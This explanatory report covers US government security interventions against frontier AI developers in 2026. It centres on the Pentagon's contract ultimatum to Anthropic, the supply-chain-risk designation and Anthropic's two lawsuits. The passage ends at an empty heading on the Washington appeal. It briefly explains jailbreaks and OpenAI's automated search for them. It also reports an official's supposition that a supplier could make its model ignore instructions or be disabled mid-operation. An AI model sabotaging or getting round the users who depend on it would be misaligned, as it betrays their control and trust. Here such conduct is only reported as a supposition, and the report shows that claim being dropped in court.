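# How frontier AI developers respond when governments intervene on security grounds

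## What a government can do to an AI developer, and what the developer can do in return

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic and OpenAI several times on national security grounds. It blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, ordered it to close two released models to foreigners, asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and asked both companies to pause a line of research. These cases all raise the question of what a developer can do when a government says its model is a security danger.

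An intervention here means any government act meant to change who may use a model, when its developer releases it, or what research the developer does. Some interventions are directives, which are written instructions backed by legal penalties. Others are requests, which carry no stated penalty and can formally be refused.

### From light regulation to intervention

On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety, as Axios recalls in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. On 23 January 2025 he signed an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". An action plan with more than 90 federal measures followed, and deregulation features prominently in the law firm Paul Hastings' summary of it. The administration reversed course in 2026, which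 Axios attributes to models that find security flaws in software very quickly, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. By late June Semafor was describing a "shift toward AI interventionism". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not quite fit Axios's explanation, because it grew out of the terms of a contract.

Four model names recur, and they are easy to confuse:

- Claude Mythos Preview is the model that Anthropic kept from the public in spring 2026 over safety concerns and gave only to selected organisations.
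- Claude Fable 5 is a later model of the Mythos class, which Anthropic released to the general public with safeguards against misuse.
- Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, for a limited group of users.
- GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's family of three models, of which Sol is the strongest and Terra and Luna are cheaper.

### The government's instruments

The mildest step a government can take is to buy from another company. Any customer can do this without finding that the developer is dangerous, and the developer loses only the contract. The Pentagon had alternatives in February 2026. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

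A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier could endanger government systems. It lets an agency exclude the supplier from contracts and tell its contractors not to give the supplier subcontracts. Two statutes authorize the designation, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and the Pentagon invoked both against Anthropic in March 2026.

Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use section 3252 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*). It protects national security systems against the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must state in writing that the action is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify committees of Congress. The section does not require the secretary to hear from the supplier first. The secretary may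 keep the reasons secret if disclosing them would do more harm than withholding them, and the supplier then cannot challenge the action through a bid protest, the usual way to dispute a federal contract decision.

The head of any executive agency can use section 4713, also in the U.S. Code. It covers information technology in general, including cloud computing, and the danger may come from "any person", so the agency doesn't have to identify an adversary. But the supplier gets more opportunity to respond. The agency must tell the supplier that a recommendation is under way, and the supplier then has 30 days to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may act first and give notice afterwards.

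By contrast, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government compel a company to supply it. Title I allows the president to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, require the company to accept contracts, and allocate its "materials, services, and facilities". Rozenshtein writes that agencies regularly use the priority power, for software as well as hardware, but have hardly used allocation since the Korean War. It is unsettled whether an order could force a company to make something it does not sell. By default, the regulations allow a company to reject an order for "an item not supplied". An AI developer could argue that its model without the usual restrictions on use is such an item, and the government could reply that the model is the same and only the terms of sale differ. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government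 on that point, but that the government would have a weaker case for ordering a developer to retrain a model. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 but apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation, according to Lawfare.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend them by five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) that the administration was still announcing energy projects under the Act in October. Those projects rely on spending powers, so they are poor evidence on whether a president could still issue a Title I order.

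Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or people. Under the deemed-export rule, they also apply inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national there is legally treated as having exported it to that person's country. Permanent residents and certain "protected individuals" are exempt, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *What is a deemed export?*. The bureau lists universities and research institutions, which know who works in their laboratories, as typical holders of deemed-export licences.

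A company that sells a model over the internet has a harder task, because it would have to know the nationality of its users, its own staff and anyone whose software calls the model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained this problem to its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written after the export-control directive of 12 June 2026. The firm describes the directive as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

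Officials can make an informal request without a statute, and the company decides whether to comply. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In a statement about GPT-5.6 that Axios printed in *Scoop* (2026), a White House official likewise said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

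That is legally correct, but OpenAI's limited launch came two weeks after the government's binding order to Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) contrasted the two at the time. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, says that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". A company that receives a request from a government with such powers has to guess what would happen if it refused.

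### The offices that act

Several offices hold these powers. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) buys models and issued the Anthropic designation. The Commerce Department runs export controls. A US official confirmed that Commerce sent the June directive, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

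The June executive order brought in other agencies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, three agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government communications; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA director uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA; the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House; and the president's science adviser, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

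Government departments do not always agree, so a company in trouble with one may find support in another. Axios reported that, two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models.

### The company's means

A company can comply with an order while objecting to it. Anthropic switched off both models in June but disputed the grounds for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI objected more mildly. It accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

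A developer can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February. Refusing a request breaks no law, but refusing an order under the Defense Production Act risks criminal penalties. A company cannot always tell beforehand whether a request will become an order or lead to a penalty that the government did not mention.

A developer can sue. Courts sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days, and Rozenshtein expects that a company under a Defense Production Act order would comply under protest and seek one immediately. The government's choice of statute affects which court hears the case. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California and the section 4713 designation in an appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*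 (2026). A developer can also use a lawsuit to enlist allies. Trade associations and people who work in AI filed briefs in the California case. Outside court, a developer can turn to customers, investors or cloud providers who have their own contacts with officials.

Technical evidence is useful when the government's case depends on a claim about what a model can do. Such claims often concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours, such as a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic relied on this distinction in June, arguing that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some narrow jailbreak, so a government that treats one as grounds for a recall could recall any model on the market. The argument has force, but Anthropic has the most to lose, and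 officials may know things about a threat that they do not share with the company.

A company can also offer the government something it wants, such as stronger safeguards, early access for government testers, or a staged release, in which a new model goes first to a small approved group and only later to the public. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a high-end chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The model went first to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions while CAISI tested the model. In the spring, people at leading AI companies had told Axios that the laboratories needed to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

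Lobbying has the most effect before a rule is final. A May draft of the June executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had called off a signing planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, PBS reported. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that the decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

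The developer's remaining option is to withdraw the product. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, and said it did so to comply with the law. Whatever the motive, such a withdrawal gives customers the government never meant to cut off a reason to want the order lifted.

### Leverage and the cost of waiting

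Leverage is anything one side can grant, withhold or impose to change the other side's decision. Much of it depends on which side loses less during a stalemate.

In a hypothetical case, a company expects to earn $10 million a week from a finished model. An agency wants extra safeguards that would cost the company $25 million, and it can hold up the release until the company agrees. If the agency loses nothing by waiting, it has no reason to compromise. Two and a half weeks of delay would cost the company as much as the safeguards, so if it expects a longer wait, it does better to agree on the first day. If the agency's own engineers needed the model to repair flaws in government networks, each week of delay would leave those networks exposed. The agency would then have a reason to accept cheaper safeguards and finish sooner, even with the law and the company's losses unchanged.

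In real cases, neither side knows the other's losses exactly, and third parties change them. A rival can win customers during a pause, and investors may worry about a company that cannot sell its best product. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to move off Claude after it designated Anthropic, which suggests that an abrupt break would have harmed it too.

### The cases

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Developer | Instrument |
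|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 4 March | Pentagon, with the president | Anthropic | Threat to use the Defense Production Act, then supply-chain-risk designation under two statutes |
| April to September | White House and Commerce Department | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others | Requests for early access and testing; executive order of 2 June |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
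| 26 June to 9 July | White House | OpenAI | Request for a staged release of GPT-5.6 |
| Late in the year | NSA | OpenAI and Anthropic | Request to pause cryptography research |
| Late in the year | European Commission and the state of California | OpenAI; in Europe also Anthropic | Regulatory questions and a lawsuit after AI agents broke into outside systems |

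## The Pentagon's contract ultimatum to Anthropic, 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two restrictions in a contract. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in one of the company's two lawsuits. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, and her narrative relies heavily on sworn statements by its staff, but the government disputed almost none of those facts.

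US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than the public and could, for example, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked the model.

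### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI network for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

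In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to accept that language, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Any concession to Anthropic would now have been an exception to Hegseth's order.

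Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. They exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several emails that became public in the lawsuit at the end of June. Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable" and offered it "one more chance to align on core principles". He also refused to distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

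Amodei held to the two limits, but his tone was conciliatory. On 15 January he wrote of his "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise and explained that the limits came from how the models behave, including how they fail. A month later he suggested that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the legal drafting, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces in part. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

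The two sides disagree about what Anthropic said in early December. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later swore that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting on 4 December, had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. AIChief reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that no employee had ever asked for a role in approving operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be honest, since Anthropic may have meant its offer of exceptions as flexibility, while an official imagining a missile attack could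 easily take it as a demand for a veto.

Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. He took this as the company questioning a use that its contract allowed. The court record does not show what worried the executive. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Amodei was more combative in public. In a long essay posted in January, he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. The Pentagon also made its case publicly. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying it would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in the press.

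### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei, Heck and others at the Pentagon on 24 February. The government does not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. The group first discussed Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

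He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A person PBS did not name called the meeting cordial, but The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times and The Atlantic, describes a cold conversation of less than an hour.

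Two days later Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. They are not quite contradictory, since a buyer can depend on a product and distrust its supplier for that very reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael made a similar argument on the All-In podcast, saying that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department and that he needed several suppliers for redundancy. But the designation statute is about sabotage by a supplier, which is a different risk from depending on one.

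The two threats relied on different assumptions about how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. Compelling Anthropic was worth the trouble only if a replacement was hard to find, while the Pentagon could exclude the company with little disruption only if it had one ready. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. That gave Anthropic some leverage, but only until the Pentagon could bring in other models. Hegseth's remark about other vendors made the threat of exclusion more believable and the threat of compulsion less so. The Act's uncertain reach further weakened the threat of compulsion, and experts told the Associated Press that using it this way would be unprecedented.

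Anthropic also chose to give up its leverage by promising a smooth transition instead of threatening to leave the military suddenly without a model. But the promise made it harder to portray the company as a saboteur, which became important in court.

Most of the Pentagon's leverage came from outside the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, an amount a supplier can survive losing. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures, including the effect on contractors who used Claude, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A high estimate helped Anthropic's lawsuit, but if it is accurate, the potential loss was at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

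### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument was about accountability. Elected leaders answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" taking their place. Michael held that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer under attack cannot wait for a vendor to interpret its usage policy. And if one supplier may forbid a lawful use on grounds of conscience, others may too, and commanders would have to plan around several companies' differing views.

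The restrictions were also hard to define. A senior official told Axios, according to Scientific American, that there was "considerable gray area" around them and that negotiating over it would be unworkable. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that any mass data collection examined by an AI is mass surveillance "by simple definition". He meant this as a warning, but his definition supports the Pentagon's case because it would cover a lot of ordinary intelligence work.

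In the same podcast appearance, Michael also raised doubts about the product, saying he feared that a supplier could deliberately make its model hallucinate or ignore instructions, according to Fortune. He added that Boeing could build commercial jets with Claude but not fighters, because Anthropic's policy preferences might influence the model's output, Semafor reported. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). On this view, Anthropic was demanding an unnecessary promise, and making it would establish that suppliers may write rules for the armed forces.

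Anthropic replied on 26 February with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons in the future, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He objected to surveillance on the basis of rights. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a rule allowing every lawful use would permit the surveillance he objected to. He said the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor, and that Claude would remain available on Anthropic's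 proposed terms for as long as a transition required.

The argument about surveillance is stronger than the one about reliability. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, Michael pressed for permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories. If that is right, the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance, and Parnell's assurance covered less than it appeared to. Reliability is a weaker ground for a contractual ban because Pentagon rules already require testing of autonomous weapons and the military can judge the results itself, although Anthropic knows a good deal about how its models fail.

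The claim that Anthropic had a veto depends largely on whether the Pentagon had alternatives. While Claude was the only model on the classified networks, a refusal by Anthropic could have delayed a lawful military use by months. Once other models were available there, a refusal would only have meant that one company declined some of the work. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to find other suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not a reason for companies that sell to the military to stop using Claude in their unrelated business.

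### The last day of talks

On the morning of the deadline, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. While the talks were still going on, Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" on X.

This account of the final hours comes from The Decoder's summary of reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic, which relied on unnamed sources. On Friday morning Anthropic learned that the Pentagon would delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which the company regarded as loopholes. By the afternoon the dispute had narrowed to bulk data. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the government would not use it on unclassified commercial data about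 Americans. The Pentagon refused these terms.

Donald Trump had reportedly told Hegseth that morning that he had prepared a post against the company. He published it at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline and while talks continued. In it, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

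Shortly before the deadline, Michael asked to speak to Amodei and was told he was in a meeting and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with the company, while requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out. If Trump had written his post by that morning, Anthropic's last offers may have had little chance of changing the outcome.

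Anthropic published its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* the same day. The company said it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House, promised to challenge any designation in court, and told customers that the statute could apply only to their work on Pentagon contracts. The last point was urgent because Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have made many customers choose between Anthropic and the military.

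### What rivals accepted

The Pentagon had been seeking substitutes for Anthropic throughout the dispute. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed in early February to put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and that Hegseth had announced xAI's Grok would join the network. In the week of the ultimatum, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google had apparently set no limits on military use. The Pentagon was still trying to bring Google's models into classified work in early March.

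OpenAI's classified agreement was the most damaging to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary, Altman called Michael and the two agreed on a rough framework within a day. But Michael told The New Yorker, as Hvylya recounts, that he was the one who called Altman, because he "needed to hurry and find alternatives". Either way, the Pentagon had a prospective replacement before Anthropic's deadline expired, and it had less to lose by letting the talks fail.

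That same week, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. He announced the agreement on Friday night, hours after the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change of policy could narrow it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this most clearly for the weapons directive, which it cites by date.

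OpenAI relied more on controlling deployment. Its models run only in the cloud, under safeguards that the company operates and can update, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic had considered a cloud-only arrangement and rejected it because drones can connect to distant data centres, where a model could still make battlefield decisions. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, said that a promise not to "direct" autonomous weapons would still allow a model to serve as one part of such a weapon.

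The agreement complicates the Pentagon's complaint about vetoes. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safeguards, which gave it more practical power to block a military request than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted this technical control but rejected Anthropic's two written exceptions to lawful use. This difference in treatment fits Shoker's view that the Pentagon wanted to avoid setting a precedent for later negotiations.

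On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract to ban deliberately tracking Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had reportedly failed over commercial data three days earlier. The Pentagon was evidently willing to put some restriction on using such data in writing, though the clause covers only intentional surveillance and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted it.

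OpenAI did not support punishing its rival. Altman told the Pentagon that a designation would strain its relations with the technology industry, and OpenAI asked it to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that workers at OpenAI and Google backed Amodei in an open letter, while Elon Musk sided with the administration. In the later lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. This support did not make up for Anthropic's loss of bargaining power, but it might have slowed the Pentagon if rival companies had also withheld their models.

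### Talks after the break

Hegseth had called his decision final, but Michael kept negotiating. On 2 March Michael signed the memo that justified the designation, which described Anthropic as hostile and as an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth formally designated the company the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The judge later treated the email as evidence that the security reasons were a pretext. It also suggests that the Pentagon, or at least Michael, saw the designation as a way to press Anthropic for a better contract. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies including the CIA, which used Claude, were privately urging a settlement, according to The New York Times' sources. Some investors had also reportedly contacted the administration.

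Amodei was conciliatory in public that week. The Information reported that he told a Morgan Stanley conference Anthropic would "try our very best" to resolve the dispute. But on 4 March, The Information published a memo he had sent to staff on 27 February. In it he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "straight up lies", and he blamed the government's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump.

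On 5 March Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations. Amodei apologised for the memo and described "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over the previous several days. Michael then wrote on X that there was "no active" negotiation (Fortune, 2026). Michael's email of the day before supports Amodei's description, though Michael may have ended the talks between the email and the post. The leak could have been the reason, but the only evidence is the timing. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

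## Anthropic's two lawsuits and their opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which require challenges in different courts. It challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where it is based. The other statute, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company that an agency excludes under that Act has 60 days from the notice to challenge the exclusion directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

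The California case was also broader, because Anthropic could challenge both Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Anthropic could also submit sworn evidence that the Pentagon had never considered, whereas an appeals court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the agency's own file. Neither court had much precedent to follow, since Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute, in September 2025.

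| Date (2026) | California (section 3252, Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban) | Washington (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Judge blocks all three measures until she can decide the case | |
| 2 April | Government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | |
| 8 April | | Court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
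| 19 May | | Oral argument |
| 27 August | Judge rules mostly for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | | Court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### The evidence in California

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the California case without a trial because the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts that mattered. The government's entire official justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The other supporting material dated from the same two days in March or from the lawsuit itself, except for a vendor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

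Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, swore that the company has no means of doing either once it has handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model also does not change by itself. A new version is a separately trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

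The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. By the summer the government told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect.

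That concession left the government without a technical reason for singling out Anthropic. Its remaining reason was that it no longer trusted the company. Michael attributed this partly to Anthropic's public statements, writing in his memo that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### How Lin ruled on each claim

Anthropic's most important claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for protected speech. It had to prove that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government replied that a contract negotiation isn't speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing publicly about how far the government should go in using AI, which is a matter of public concern even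 if a contract prompted the argument. She relied on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and on the complaints about the press in Michael's memo, as evidence of the motive.

The government then had to show it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin found that the government had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while praising the product, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers also said it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

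The last of these arguments is not very convincing. Hegseth did say on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, that the designation would follow if Anthropic refused his terms, and he gave no hint that he would impose it if Anthropic accepted. But Amodei had already published his essay and spoken to The New York Times by then, and the burden of proof was on the government, which had counted press statements against the company in its own memo. A dispute over military terms also does little to explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

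Courts apply a more lenient test to the government's reactions to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a customer who ends a contract does not also forbid other companies from dealing with the supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At a hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

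Anthropic also won on due process, the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a hearing. That right applies when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. Unless there is an emergency, officials must then explain their reasons and hear the company before they act. Lin drew on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. She thought that Anthropic could have used a hearing to correct the mistake about remote access before the Pentagon relied on it.

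Lin based her reading of section 3252 on the verbs "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "subvert", which she took to describe covert attacks. Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Under the Pentagon's reading, any supplier that asked awkward questions or bargained stubbornly could become a potential adversary. Lin also noted that the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help.

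The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires. The statute obliges the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth did not do so in his letters to the committees. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was also the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin answered that Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

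Lin also found the designation arbitrary, the legal term for a decision without genuine and reasoned grounds. She cited how quickly officials produced a file for a decision that Hegseth had already announced, the government's changing explanations, and Michael's email of 4 March saying that a deal was close. On a separate claim, she held that nine agencies that had obeyed Trump's post, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had issued orders without legal authority.

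Anthropic lost on a few points. It had argued that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, but Lin found that the company had not shown this clearly enough because it had cited procurement statutes only in passing. Its claim about unauthorised orders failed against five agencies that had taken only interim steps, including the Commerce Department and NASA. It lost entirely against the Federal Reserve Board and a few other bodies that had done nothing to carry out Trump's order.

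Lin held that Anthropic should get a declaration that the measures were unlawful, a permanent injunction, and the cancellation of both the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's contractor ban. The government had admitted that no statute supported the contractor ban but refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin also refused to delay the injunction for a week, because the government had complied with her preliminary order for five months without identifying any harm. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully.

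Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company was pleased with the ruling and remained focused on "working productively with the government" (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The appeals court in Washington

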